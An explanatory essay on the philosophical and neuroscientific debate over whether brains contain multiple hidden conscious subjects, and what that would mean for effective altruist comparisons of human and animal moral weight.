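# Whether Brains Contain Many Conscious Minds: Rethink Priorities on the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis

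## The hypothesis and where it came from

The conscious subsystems hypothesis is the idea that a brain may hold more than one conscious mind. Besides the person or animal that others deal with, some parts of the brain would have their own experiences, which that person or animal would never know about. The idea belongs to the philosophy of mind, but much of the recent interest in it comes from donors who want to compare causes. A donor with a fixed sum could, for instance, spend it on bed nets to protect people from malaria or on campaigns to get hens out of cages. Choosing between them requires an exchange rate between human and chicken welfare, and the number of minds in each brain would change that rate.

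Rethink Priorities, a research organization, worked on the exchange rate from May 2021 to October 2022 in its Moral Weight Project. It published the work as a sequence of posts on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In the fifth post, *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* (2022), Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules asked whether brains hold extra minds and, if so, whether donors should act differently.

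### What the project was trying to measure

The donor wants a moral weight, which is how much one animal's welfare counts compared with another's. If a chicken had a moral weight of 0.1 relative to a human, sparing ten chickens a day of pain would be worth as much as sparing one person a day of comparable pain.

Two working assumptions narrow the question. The first is hedonism, the view that only experiences that feel good or bad make a life go better or worse. How pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels is called its valence. A toothache has negative valence, a warm bath has positive valence, and the sight of a gray wall probably has none. The second assumption is that equal amounts of welfare have equal value, whoever has them, so a chicken's pain matters as much as an equal amount of human pain. Under these assumptions, language and reason matter only insofar as they change what an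 animal feels.

The remaining question is how much an animal can feel, and most of the project went into estimating welfare ranges. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given time. It is usually expressed relative to a human's, so a range of 0.5 is half as wide as a human's. Measuring welfare this way assumes that each animal has only one conscious subject. If a human brain contained several hundred subjects that could suffer, an accurate welfare range for the one that talks would leave out most of the suffering in that brain.

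### The definition

Fischer and colleagues define Conscious Subsystems as the claim that brains have subsystems with phenomenally conscious states that the brain's usual subject cannot access. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you taste coffee but presumably not when a kidney filters blood. The usual subject, or reporting subject, is the one that expresses its experiences, as when a person says "my knee hurts" or a hen limps.

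Brains do a great deal of work outside a person's awareness, such as regulating their own blood flow. According to the hypothesis, some of that work is felt, but not by the subject who reports experiences. When a person stubs a toe, for example, a circuit that handles signals from the foot might have an unpleasant experience of its own that the person is unaware of.

Calling such a circuit a second subject requires the further assumption that experiences cut off from one another belong to different subjects. Fischer and colleagues grant this assumption for the sake of argument, but they call it controversial and don't endorse it. It matters less than one might expect to a strict hedonist who adds up pains, because a pain the person doesn't notice adds to the total whether it belongs to that person or to a second subject in the same brain.

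Some theorists would stop this line of thought earlier with an anti-nesting principle, under which no conscious system can contain or be part of another. This principle rules out both a conscious nation made up of conscious citizens and smaller conscious minds within a conscious person's brain.

### Four hundred to one

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a chicken brain has about 220 million. If the number of conscious subsystems is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has about 390 times as many as a chicken, regardless of subsystem size. With one subsystem per 220 million neurons, a human would have about 390 and a chicken would have 1. With one per 10,000 neurons, a human would have about 8.6 million and a chicken about 22,000.

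Suppose also that every subsystem hurts when the reporting subject hurts. If a human and a chicken then appeared to be in similar pain, there would be about 400 times as much pain in the human, and relieving the human's pain could be 400 times as important. Fischer and colleagues use this example to show what is at stake, and each of its assumptions could be false.

The argument can matter even to someone who doubts it. A risk-neutral expected utility maximizer ranks actions only by their probability-weighted total value. To such a person, a one-in-a-thousand chance of sparing a million animals is worth as much as sparing a thousand for certain. A modest credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1) that each human brain contains hundreds of extra minds that can suffer can therefore greatly change how that person weighs helping humans against helping animals, which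 is why this speculative claim about the brain interested donors.

### From brain size to hidden qualia

Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, came to the idea by asking whether bigger brains matter more, a question on which he remains undecided. In an essay begun in 2013 on his site Reducing Suffering, he gives two reasons to think they do. A surgeon could in principle split one brain into two separate individuals, and large brains could contain parts isolated enough to resemble small individual brains. Against size, he points out that a stubbed toe may excite more nerve tissue in a human than a fatal shock does in a fruit fly, yet the shock may be the most overwhelming thing in the fly's world.

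Tomasik himself discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reveals a gap in the splitting argument. Bostrom imagines sliding an insulator down the middle of a digital brain's wires, so that current can no longer cross from one half to the other. He thinks this turns one mind into two, because nothing that happens in one half can then affect the other. If he is right, the fact that cutting a brain can produce two minds is no evidence that there were two before the cut.

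In *Hidden Qualia* (2016), the philosopher Derek Shiller asked a related question about experiences themselves. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a tomato or the painfulness of a stubbed toe. Shiller calls qualia hidden if introspection does not dispose whoever has them to form or change any beliefs about them. His argument assumes that qualia are real and that having one never consists, even partly, in believing that you have it.

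Shiller argues that hidden qualia are possible by starting with qualia that are merely hard to notice, like the hum of an air conditioner during an absorbing lecture. If the hum is part of the listener's experience all along, then qualia can be more or less hidden, and Shiller sees no principled reason to deny that some could be completely hidden. (A critic could answer that there is a principled difference between a quale that is very hard to notice and one that is impossible to notice.) Shiller also appeals to animals. Many philosophers doubt that a mouse can form beliefs about its own experiences. If they are right and a mouse feels pain, its pain is hidden in Shiller's sense.

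Two further arguments aim to show that people probably do have hidden qualia:

- The exceptionality argument compares introspection with eyesight. Human eyes miss ultraviolet light and very small objects because seeing them would not have repaid the cost to human ancestors. Introspection presumably has costs too, and it would be an exceptional faculty if it caught everything.
- The argument from varieties lists five places where hidden qualia might lie: regions remote from the cortex, duplicate processing in the two hemispheres, neural noise, deep sleep, and constant background feelings that never change enough to be worth noticing. If each has some fair chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is considerably higher.

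The cerebellum is Shiller's main example of a remote region. It has a great many neurons, which work in the same basic way as those in the cortex. It takes in information about the body's position and helps guide movement, and he judges it at least as complex as the brain of a simple vertebrate. He thinks anyone who finds it somewhat plausible that most vertebrates have experiences should also find it somewhat plausible that the cerebellum produces them.

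In the argument from varieties, if each of the five candidates has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 41 percent, provided that they are independent, as Shiller stipulates. They may well not be. Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, interviewed Shiller for *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller, January 24, 2017* (2017). Shiller described a scenario in which hidden qualia are impossible and all five candidates fail together, because experience might arise only when introspection connects a perceptual process to the brain's model of itself.

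Shiller concludes only that nobody is justified in ruling out hidden qualia, even by appealing to an intimate acquaintance with their own mind. People cannot notice the absence of something they could not detect if it were there.

Shiller's thesis also differs from Conscious Subsystems because his hidden qualia contribute to what it is like to be the person who cannot detect them. In the interview, he distinguished this from the proposal that a part of the brain, such as the cerebellum, is a conscious subject in its own right. Nor does anything in the 2016 paper imply a large number of sufferers. Neural static or a constant hum might have no valence, and duplicated hemispheres would at most double their number.

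### Hidden subjects in Muehlhauser's report

Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* investigates which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. It discusses hidden qualia as part of a debate about how complex consciousness has to be. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can correctly guess the tilt of a line there. Their brains evidently process the line without any experience of it, and many theorists infer that consciousness takes more than simple processing. In an appendix, Muehlhauser sees real merit in the reply that this processing may be conscious, but that the experience never reaches the parts of the brain that introspect and talk, and that there may even be "hidden conscious subjects."

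As evidence, he considers a patient known as G.K., whom the philosopher Ned Block discusses. After a brain injury, G.K. could identify an object on either side, but when there was one on each side, he reported only the one on the right. When he denied seeing a face on the left, a brain region called the fusiform face area responded almost as strongly as when he reported one. G.K. may have experienced a face without knowing it, or the experience may require something besides activity in that region. He would report no face in either case, so we can't tell from his reports which explanation is right.

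The case also illustrates the difference between a neural correlate of consciousness and an explanatory theory of it. A neural correlate is a brain condition that reliably accompanies reported experience, whether or not it explains that experience. Fusiform activity is a candidate correlate for the experience of seeing faces. An explanatory theory is harder to produce because it has to explain what consciousness is and why certain physical systems have it. Block remarks that nobody supposes a fusiform face area kept alive in a bottle would experience faces.

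Muehlhauser also looked at split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied these patients for decades, has changed his mind more than once about whether they have two streams of consciousness; in 2016 he wrote of "ample evidence" that they do. Shiller takes these cases to show that ordinary brains contain at least two subjects, and he suspects that other cuts might reveal more. Muehlhauser thinks that even if each hemisphere can support a rich stream of experience once separated, we learn little about whether an intact brain supports many simple ones. He found all the arguments for hidden qualia inconclusive, and he left moral weight outside the report's scope.

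Carl Shulman again applied the idea to moral weight in 2020, comparing parts of the human brain with whole insect brains, and the philosopher Dustin Crummett advanced the hypothesis again in 2022. Fischer and colleagues caution that Shulman and Tomasik may sometimes mean instead that experience consists of small components, rather like pixels. On this reading, a larger brain has more of these components within a single subject's experience, without containing any hidden minds.

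### Other ways from neurons to moral weight

Conscious Subsystems is one of four arguments for linking neuron counts to moral weight that Shriver examined for the same project in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*. The most familiar is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals have more moral weight. Shriver doubts both claims. Bees do surprisingly sophisticated things with very few neurons, and hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on a test.

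Another argument is that extra neurons produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain. Brain scans offer little support for this. In the summary that Rethink Priorities published as the fourth post, Shriver cites one study that linked greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, and others that linked greater pain with smaller volume in pain-related areas. A further argument is that the abilities that matter morally each need some minimum number of neurons. Shriver agrees, but thinks it makes more sense to test animals for the abilities themselves.

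The subsystems route increases the number of subjects who have an experience without changing how strong each experience is. Its appeal is clearest under functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of its role among inputs, outputs and other states. On that view, pain might be the state that injury causes and that makes an animal guard the wound and want relief. Extra neurons in that role need not add pain unless they let the brain fill the role many times over. In the comments under the fourth post, Shriver agreed with Muehlhauser that hidden qualia or conscious subsystems were another key route, and that a full picture of the debate would have to include it.

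An example in Shriver's report shows how a neuron-count multiplier works, whatever the justification for it. Ten people and 5,000 chickens could each gain two points on a ten-point welfare scale. The people would gain 20 units in total. The chickens would gain 10,000, equivalent to about 25.6 human units if each chicken unit counts for 1/390 of a human unit. The report gives this total as 12.82 because it omits the two-point gain, and it therefore favors the people. With the correct total, the chickens gain more than the people.

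Shriver would keep neuron counts as one factor in a broader measure of moral weight. Fischer and colleagues do not currently recommend acting on the conscious subsystems hypothesis.

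## The case for many conscious minds in one brain

Fischer and colleagues reject the hypothesis, but they begin by building an argument for it from two premises:

1. The isolation premise: some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. The nesting premise: a subsystem that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.

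It follows that some neural subsystems are conscious. How many there are, and whether any of them can suffer, are further questions.

### Minds made of minds

A thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism" supports the nesting premise. Block imagines a body that looks human but has a head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there send signals to the muscles. A card on the wall shows what state the system is in. Each man follows one simple rule. For example, when the card shows a G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to an M. None of them has to understand what the body is doing, but together their rules reproduce how a particular person gets from sensations and inner states to actions and new inner states. The body therefore behaves just as that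 person would.

Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, who numbered about a billion at the time. Each carries a two-way radio linked to other people and to the artificial body, and satellites display the card to everyone. For an hour, the nation does what your brain does. (A billion people is far fewer than 86 billion neurons, and Fischer and colleagues leave open whether it would be enough.) If functionalism is true, the nation has your mental states for that hour. Block thought this was absurd and took it as a reason to reject functionalism.

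A functionalist can instead accept that the nation would be conscious, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel did in 2015. The citizens stay conscious while they use their radios, so the nation would be a conscious whole with conscious parts, which is the kind of nesting the premise requires. But this is only one case. Each citizen has a complete brain, most of which has nothing to do with the radio, while a patch of cortex constantly exchanges signals with its neighbors. Someone could therefore grant that the nation would be conscious and still doubt that the patch keeps whatever experience it would have had alone.

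The philosopher François Kammerer also defended an anti-nesting principle in 2015. Hilary Putnam had already stipulated in the 1960s that no conscious being has conscious parts. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes a similar rule. The theory equates consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly how much the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Under its rule, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

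Defenders of nesting find these rules arbitrary. In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (2021), the philosopher James Blackmon points out that whether a thing has the most of anything depends on what it is compared with. Under Tononi's theory, one system could therefore be conscious while an exact physical duplicate was not, because the duplicate was part of something with a higher score.

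A commenter under the fifth post made the same complaint using the example of a single neuron, Fred. You would still be conscious without Fred, so the commenter asked why the rest of your brain isn't conscious now. If it isn't, then whether billions of cells are together conscious depends on one cell outside the group, which the commenter called "weirdly extrinsic." This is a good objection to a rule whose only purpose is to exclude unwanted minds, but it is weaker against functionalists, who have always held that a state's connections to other things partly determine what state it is.

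### Carving brains up and joining them together

Carl Shulman offered support for the isolation premise in a 2020 discussion on the EA Forum. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and a human brain has roughly 86,000 times as many. Shulman thought a human brain could be divided into many thousands of subnetworks that each exceed a honeybee's brain in complexity or in particular abilities. If honeybees are conscious, it is natural to ask why these subnetworks wouldn't be.

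St. Jules replied that someone carving up a brain might end up with "garbage." Attention, for example, seems to depend on many regions working together, and a piece cut out without rewiring might do very little. One percent of a human brain has about as many neurons as the brain of a magpie, a bird that can pass a mirror test for self-recognition. St. Jules doubted, though without much confidence, that any 1 percent of a human brain would be about as conscious as a magpie, with all the senses and emotions that people and magpies share.

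The bee's neurons form a complete control system for an animal, while a million neurons from the human visual cortex might perform only one step of a longer process. If Shulman allowed the carver to rewire each piece until it worked, that would show only that the tissue could become a mind, whereas the isolation premise is about subsystems as they are.

Shulman also imagined a billion people gradually joining their brains through neural interfaces, exchanging memories, sensations and instructions for action until they behave as a single organism. He doubted that their total experience or moral weight would shrink to that of one to ten people, and guessed that it would stay at least on the same order as before. St. Jules initially shared this intuition, since linking the brains seems only to add things. But he also considered that the intuition might be wrong if the connections created redundancy,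 so that each part had less work to do.

If linking minds does not destroy them in this case, perhaps it does not destroy them inside a single brain either. The comparison is imperfect because the billion people were all conscious before they joined, while the parts of an ordinary brain have never existed separately. Shulman's conclusion is also about the total amount of experience, so one giant mind with that much experience would satisfy it as well as a billion minds inside a giant one. The thought experiment therefore supports the idea that big brains contain hidden subjects less than it supports the idea that they matter more.

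### Theories that fit very small systems

St. Jules (2020), who co-wrote the case against the hypothesis two years later, gave a different argument that bears on the isolation premise. In *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, he asked how small a system could be and still satisfy the leading scientific theories of consciousness.

According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something, such as a cup on the table, when the brain broadcasts information about it to many subsystems, including those for memory and speech. St. Jules asks what "global" means here, since a signal can be global within a small circuit without reaching the rest of the brain. Unless reaching the whole brain is special, the small circuit also meets the theory's condition for consciousness.

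Recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to signals that loop back instead of only traveling forward. St. Jules quotes a paper whose "small network argument" is that two neurons connected in both directions already form such a loop. According to the paper, seven neurons are enough for a network capable of learning and working memory. St. Jules adds that an electron also takes part in a loop, because it influences other particles and they influence it. He concludes that these theories give no principled reason to rule out panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, though he does not claim that panpsychism is true.

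Brian Tomasik, who is sympathetic to the argument, asked in the comments how St. Jules would answer someone who called it a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Four legs and a top make a table, but many people would say that a single leg is a different kind of thing from a table. St. Jules replied that he saw no good place to draw a line. He thought the theories had not identified any property of whole brains that small systems lack altogether.

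In a note added to the top of the post in October 2022, St. Jules wrote that he had overextended some of the theories and perhaps misinterpreted others. He now thought global workspace theory was better understood as describing neural correlates of consciousness in humans than as explaining what makes anything conscious, though he said this also counts against the theories. The correction removes much of the argument's support, because a neural correlate of consciousness in humans is not evidence about whether two neurons on their own are conscious.

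Even in its original form, the argument would not have given donors a number to use, because if every loop is conscious, there is no obvious unit to count. St. Jules also knew of no plausible way to distinguish suffering or pleasure from other conscious states in terms of basic physical processes.

Some philosophers accept panpsychism for other reasons. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, argues that the view seems to entail various conscious subjects within each human organism. He raises the possibility that their lives are unsuitable for a sophisticated center of consciousness.

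Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, defines a "non-agential subject" as one that exists within an organism and has morally significant experiences, but is not morally responsible for some or all of the organism's voluntary actions. He argues that typical adults may well contain such subjects. His definition is based on moral responsibility, while Fischer and colleagues' is based on which experiences the reporting subject can access. A subsystem would fit both definitions if it suffered without the reporting subject noticing and had no control over what the body did.

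The ethical consequences would extend beyond comparisons between species. A prison sentence might also punish subjects in the prisoner's brain who took no part in the crime. A runner who chooses to run a painful marathon might be imposing the pain on other subjects in the same brain who never agreed to it. Crummett argues only that non-agential subjects are a real possibility, which he thinks is enough for ethicists to take them seriously.

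### One hemisphere at a time

The best physical evidence for conscious subsystems concerns the two cerebral hemispheres. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, commenting under the fifth post, agreed that the hypothesis was not firmly established but noted that the isolation premise needs no theoretical argument in the case of hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and afterward the patient can say that they are conscious. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (Blackmon 2016) reports that some of these patients finish college and hold regular jobs.

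Before such an operation, doctors may use the Wada test to find out what each hemisphere can do. They inject a barbiturate into the carotid artery to put one hemisphere to sleep, usually for a few minutes, while the patient tries to name and remember objects. They then repeat the test on the other side. The patient is impaired but conscious both times, which suggests that neither hemisphere is necessary for consciousness. But the drug normally reaches only two of the three main arteries on its side, so part of the "sleeping" hemisphere may be awake.

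Blackmon, who also commented under the post, called the Wada test "strong medical evidence of conscious subsystems." His 2016 paper uses it to argue that a hemisphere is conscious even before its partner goes to sleep:

1. There is something it is like to lose the use of a hemisphere. A patient may notice, for instance, that she can no longer speak.
2. To experience that loss, she must earlier have experienced interacting with the hemisphere.
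3. The earlier experience depended only on the part of the brain that stayed awake, because only something separate from the lost hemisphere can interact with it and then lose it.
4. So that part of the brain was already having experiences of its own.

The same reasoning applies to the other hemisphere. Blackmon concludes that a typical person has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole brain.

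A critic could say that the whole brain had the earlier experience and that a single subject then shrank. When a man loses a leg, nobody concludes that a one-legged man had existed inside him all along. Blackmon assumes that a physical thing's experience depends only on its intrinsic physical properties. The right hemisphere hardly changes internally at the instant the left one stops functioning, so if it is conscious just afterward, then on this assumption it was conscious just before. But an anti-nesting principle is incompatible with this assumption, so the medical evidence can't settle the dispute about nesting.

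The argument works equally well for a minor stroke or the death of one cell, and Blackmon accepts that a brain would then contain many billions of minds, most of them overlapping. The philosopher Thomas Nagel warned in 1971 that anyone who credits us all with two minds will have trouble stopping there, and that the number may become arbitrary. Blackmon concedes that we don't know how much brain a mind requires, but replies that we didn't know this before either.

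There may also be no exact number of conscious minds in a brain. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue that there could be cases where it is indeterminate whether there is one subject or several. Roelofs expected the same difficulty if conscious subsystems can overlap, as the hemispheres would. The system that reports being conscious after surgery is a hemisphere together with the midbrain and other lower structures, which both hemispheres share in an intact brain.

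Split-brain patients still have both hemispheres, which makes them the better test of whether two minds can exist at once. Blackmon describes a patient, Joe, whose right hemisphere received the word "toad" while his left received "stool." Joe's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, drew something like a toad. When researchers asked what he had seen, he said "stool," and his left hand then drew a three-legged stool. He never drew a toadstool. The right hemisphere seems to have learned the word "stool" only by hearing Joe say it.

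Even so, a split-brain patient's hemispheres remain connected through lower parts of the brain, which may pass some information between them. That makes it hard to tell which hemisphere is responsible for what. Blackmon prefers the evidence from patients with one working hemisphere because it avoids this problem, although those patients can show only one conscious hemisphere at a time.

### Cortex in isolation

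Another operation, hemispherotomy, comes closer to testing the isolation premise directly. Surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply, but cut its connections to the other hemisphere and to the lower parts of the brain. The disconnected hemisphere can no longer sense the world or move the body, so nobody can tell from behavior whether it is conscious.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, looked for signs of consciousness in the electrical activity of surgically disconnected cortex. They analyzed scalp recordings of ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region toward the back of one hemisphere in the other three. After surgery, activity on the connected side still resembled wakefulness.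 The isolated cortex produced slow waves of less than two cycles per second, and its balance of slow and fast activity resembled that of children in deep sleep. The balance shifted in this direction in all ten patients, and the pattern persisted in recordings made up to almost three years after surgery.

Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. People are not always unconscious in deep sleep, since they sometimes report dreams when woken from it, and the isolated cortex cannot report anything.

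Brain scans are more ambiguous. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied 26 people after hemispherotomy but could analyze the isolated side in only eight. They still found coordinated activity there in the default-mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people daydream or remember. They consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. As Colombo and colleagues note, similar coordination can persist in coma and under general anesthesia, so the scans are compatible with the isolated hemisphere being unconscious.

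Together with the evidence from hemispherectomy, these results suggest that what a subsystem is isolated from matters a great deal. The hemisphere that supports a conscious patient has lost its connections to the other hemisphere but kept those to the thalamus and brainstem. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of these deeper connections, because the healthy hemisphere was also cut off from the other one and its activity did not slow significantly.

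Smaller pieces of cortex seem to show even fewer signs of consciousness. In animal experiments, isolated slabs of cortex also produce slow waves, and small slabs fall silent for long periods. This is a problem for the view that thousands of small patches of cortex are conscious on their own. A defender of that view could reply that surgery removes a patch's normal inputs along with its neighbors. A fairer test would keep supplying those inputs, which would require imitating the rest of the brain.

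### From a few minds to hundreds

In the sixth post of the Moral Weight Project sequence, Joe Gottlieb reviewed the evidence that an animal can have more than one conscious subject. He assumes each animal has one subject unless robust evidence supports more. He considers the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's argument about split-brain patients. Each hemisphere can support experience, but the patient cannot report or act on both hemispheres' experiences together. Schechter infers that no single subject has them together, so there must be two subjects. The inference is contested because experiences might be felt together even if the patient can't use them together. Gottlieb puts his credence in multiple subjects at no more than 0.1.

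Gottlieb is more doubtful about octopuses, whose arms can do a good deal without the central brain. A severed arm pulls away from a pinprick, but so do the legs of people with complete spinal cord injuries, who feel nothing there. When a researcher injected acid into octopuses' arms, the animals groomed the injured spot until a local anesthetic took effect. But the central brain seems to process information about the injury, so the octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling anything. He gives a credence of 0.025 to the idea that an octopus normally contains nine subjects with welfare, one for the central brain and one for each arm.

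This skepticism comes partly from his starting assumption. If hidden subjects are as hard to detect as Shiller's hidden qualia, a lack of evidence for them is only weak evidence against them. Someone who started with a higher credence in extra minds would find less reason in Gottlieb's review to lower it.

In reply to Roelofs, St. Jules wrote that adding one or two minds, or even doubling or tripling the number, would make little difference to priorities between species. Chickens also have two hemispheres, and Gottlieb notes that birds' brains normally resemble the split-brain condition. If people and chickens each had three minds instead of one, the ratio between them would not change. Even if only people had the extra two, the ratio would be three to one, compared with the 400 to one that first made the hypothesis matter to donors.

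## The case against, and how defenders can answer

Fischer and colleagues mainly criticize the isolation premise, the claim that some parts of a brain would be conscious on their own. They think its supporters misread both the science of consciousness and functionalism.

### What matching brains to reports can show

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so researchers look for its neural correlates by asking people what they notice. In a typical experiment, a picture flashes so briefly that a volunteer sees it only some of the time. The researchers record her brain activity on every trial and compare the trials on which she reports seeing the picture with the rest. Brain activity that occurs only when she reports seeing the picture is a candidate correlate.

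Researchers may then say that brains with this condition are conscious. Fischer and colleagues read this as shorthand for a claim about brains that have the condition and can also report. The experiments leave open whether the condition would come with experience in something that can't report at all. To show what goes wrong when people forget this, they recast St. Jules's electron example as an argument for panpsychism:

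1. Brains that engage in recurrent processing are conscious.
2. Electrons do something that, in the abstract, is recurrent processing.
3. So panpsychism is true.

The evidence for the first line comes from people, in whom a certain kind of looping, or "recurrent", signal seems to accompany reports of experience. The word also fits the case of electrons, but nobody has found such a link for them, since electrons don't report experiences.

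Some proponents of recurrent processing theory do mean to explain what consciousness is, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge. The theory's originator, Victor Lamme, may be one of them. In a passage that St. Jules quoted in 2020, Lamme argued that the leading theories imply a limited panpsychism covering all animals and possibly plants. The electron argument would extend consciousness even more widely.

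The isolation premise therefore faces a dilemma. A theory that only lists correlates of consciousness gives no reason to think that a patch of cortex with one of those correlates would be conscious alone. A theory that explains consciousness does give a reason, but Fischer and colleagues think it deserves a much lower credence, though they don't put a number on the difference. Experiments on people support the correlation fairly directly. The explanation also has to hold for systems that nobody can question, and no experiment can clearly refute that part of it.

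Integrated information theory has versions of both kinds, as Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. In the "weak" versions, researchers look for measures of integrated information that track consciousness. The "strong" version equates every experience with a causal structure, whatever the system is made of. Only the strong version could be used to determine whether an isolated patch of cortex is conscious, but it includes Tononi's rule against overlapping minds, so a defender who relies on it for the isolation premise would lose the nesting premise.

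The theory also counts against Shiller's main candidate for a hidden source of experience, the cerebellum. According to Albantakis, the theory implies that the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, despite having more neurons than the cortex, because it is divided into modules through which signals mostly travel one way.

### Hens don't report either

A defender can answer that any theory meant to cover animals must also go beyond human reports. If the science of consciousness applies only to creatures that can describe their experiences, it doesn't apply to hens or to most of the Moral Weight Project's other subjects.

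*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) objects to a proposal to test theories of consciousness on humans alone. The proposal amounts to saying that nonhuman behavior carries no information about consciousness, which the paper calls "an incredibly strong claim." Researchers already study consciousness in octopuses and their relatives, whose nervous systems are very different from ours.

Fischer and colleagues' objection still allows inferences from humans to animals. They say the inference from a human correlate is often confused when there is no independent reason to think the other system is conscious. A hen gives us such a reason when she limps and guards an injured leg. Albantakis likewise allows that evolutionary relatedness and similar mental abilities may help us extrapolate from humans to animals. Such extrapolation works best for species whose brain structures share a common ancestry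 with ours, as in many mammals, and becomes less certain for more distantly related species, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) points out.

By these standards, there is better evidence that hens are conscious than that patches of human cortex are. A patch is made of human tissue, but it corresponds to a patch of another animal's brain, not to the whole animal, and it does nothing that resembles the behavior of an animal in pain. One can therefore accept that hens are conscious without accepting that patches are. The difference in evidence is smaller for insects, because the case for their consciousness rests almost entirely on behavior.

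The philosopher Henry Shevlin describes a harder problem in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. Many theories identify consciousness with some kind of information processing. If an engineer could build a simple device that did this processing but plainly wasn't conscious, the theory would be false. Shevlin's example concerns higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious if its owner has a thought about it. He imagines a camera connected to a processor that models the room, and a monitoring unit that records the processor's state. The device seems to have thoughts about its own vision.

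A theorist could accept that the device is conscious. Tononi took this approach when a critic showed that a simple network of logic gates could score arbitrarily high on his measure. A theorist could also deny that the device's records are really thoughts. Or they could apply the theory only to humans, but then it no longer explains what consciousness is. Shevlin adds that if a mechanism produces consciousness in people but not in a simple robot, people must have something else that matters.

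Defenders can make the same demand about brains. Anyone who thinks that broadcasting information makes a whole brain conscious, but not a small circuit that does the same thing, should be able to say what the circuit lacks. Nobody has done so convincingly. But defenders need an answer too, because without one there is no way to tell whether small circuits have whatever is required.

Shevlin suggests judging whole systems by broad abilities such as general intelligence. A hen would do better on such a test than a patch of cortex. But the test could never detect a subject that had no control over behavior, so it would exclude hidden subjects without giving evidence against them.

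The dilemma is weak in Roelofs's example of the hemispheres, where patients' own reports provide the support that would otherwise have to come from a theory.

### A fly's worth of neurons

A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 430,000 times as many. Even if flies are conscious and being part of a larger system doesn't prevent consciousness, it doesn't follow that a human brain contains hundreds of thousands of conscious subsystems.

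Fischer and colleagues reply that functionalism doesn't support this step. A circuit has to play the right role, and no number of neurons guarantees that it does. A few thousand transistors can make a simple calculator, but the same number cut from a memory chip can't add.

Evolution gives another reason to doubt that any part of a human brain works like a fly's brain. A fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, so it has to find food, avoid danger and choose between the two. Each part of a human brain evolved to help a person survive by working with the other parts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them also did everything a fly needs. After considering how the human brain is organized and how far its signals travel, Rethink Priorities calls it almost certain that no fly-sized subsystem has functions identical to those of a fly's brain.

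But a defender only needs the functions to be similar enough for consciousness, not identical. Most people think hens feel pain, even though pain doesn't play exactly the same role in a hen as in a person, since a hen can't describe it or ask for medicine.

How much similarity is enough depends on how finely a functionalist describes the role. If pain is any state that registers damage and changes what a system does next, it may occur in many small circuits, including those in the spinal cord that pull a foot off a tack. If it also requires weighing the injury against hunger and remembering where it happened, few circuits will qualify, and some insects may not either. To accept conscious flies and reject conscious circuits, a functionalist needs a description that only the flies satisfy. Choosing among actions for a whole body is a reasonable candidate, but the functionalist would have to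 argue that consciousness depends on it.

A defender could also treat the rest of the brain as the circuit's environment, so that signals from neighboring regions count as its inputs and signals to them as its outputs. This gives every circuit inputs and outputs, but it doesn't show that any circuit relates them in the right way.

Fischer and colleagues recognize the lower standard, asking defenders for positive evidence that some subsets of the human brain have functions at least similar enough to those of conscious animals. They have no such evidence themselves and know of no neuroscientist who claims to have any. That is a good reason for a low credence, but it doesn't justify being nearly as certain as they are about identical functions.

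### Functions that come few at a time

Another objection is that some of the functions needed for suffering may occur only once, or a few times, in each brain. Fischer and colleagues suggest several candidates:

- selective attention, and a model of one's own attention
- executive functions, such as holding back an impulse
- deliberately seeking or avoiding something, as opposed to a reflex
- optimism and pessimism bias, where mood affects whether an animal treats an ambiguous signal as good news or bad

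Many of these functions seem to bring together information from much of the brain or force it through a bottleneck. The authors think some of them are very unlikely to be duplicated thousands of times in one brain.

Defenders could reply with the small network argument. A minimal circuit for picking the strongest of several signals, a simple form of attention, needs only six or seven neurons, and a brain could hold a huge number of them. But picking the strongest signal is only one ingredient of suffering. As Fischer and colleagues point out, each subsystem would need its own instance of every function that suffering requires, and the instances would have to fit together. A brain with a million damage detectors but one system for deliberate avoidance would have only one complete set of these functions, unless the sets could share parts.

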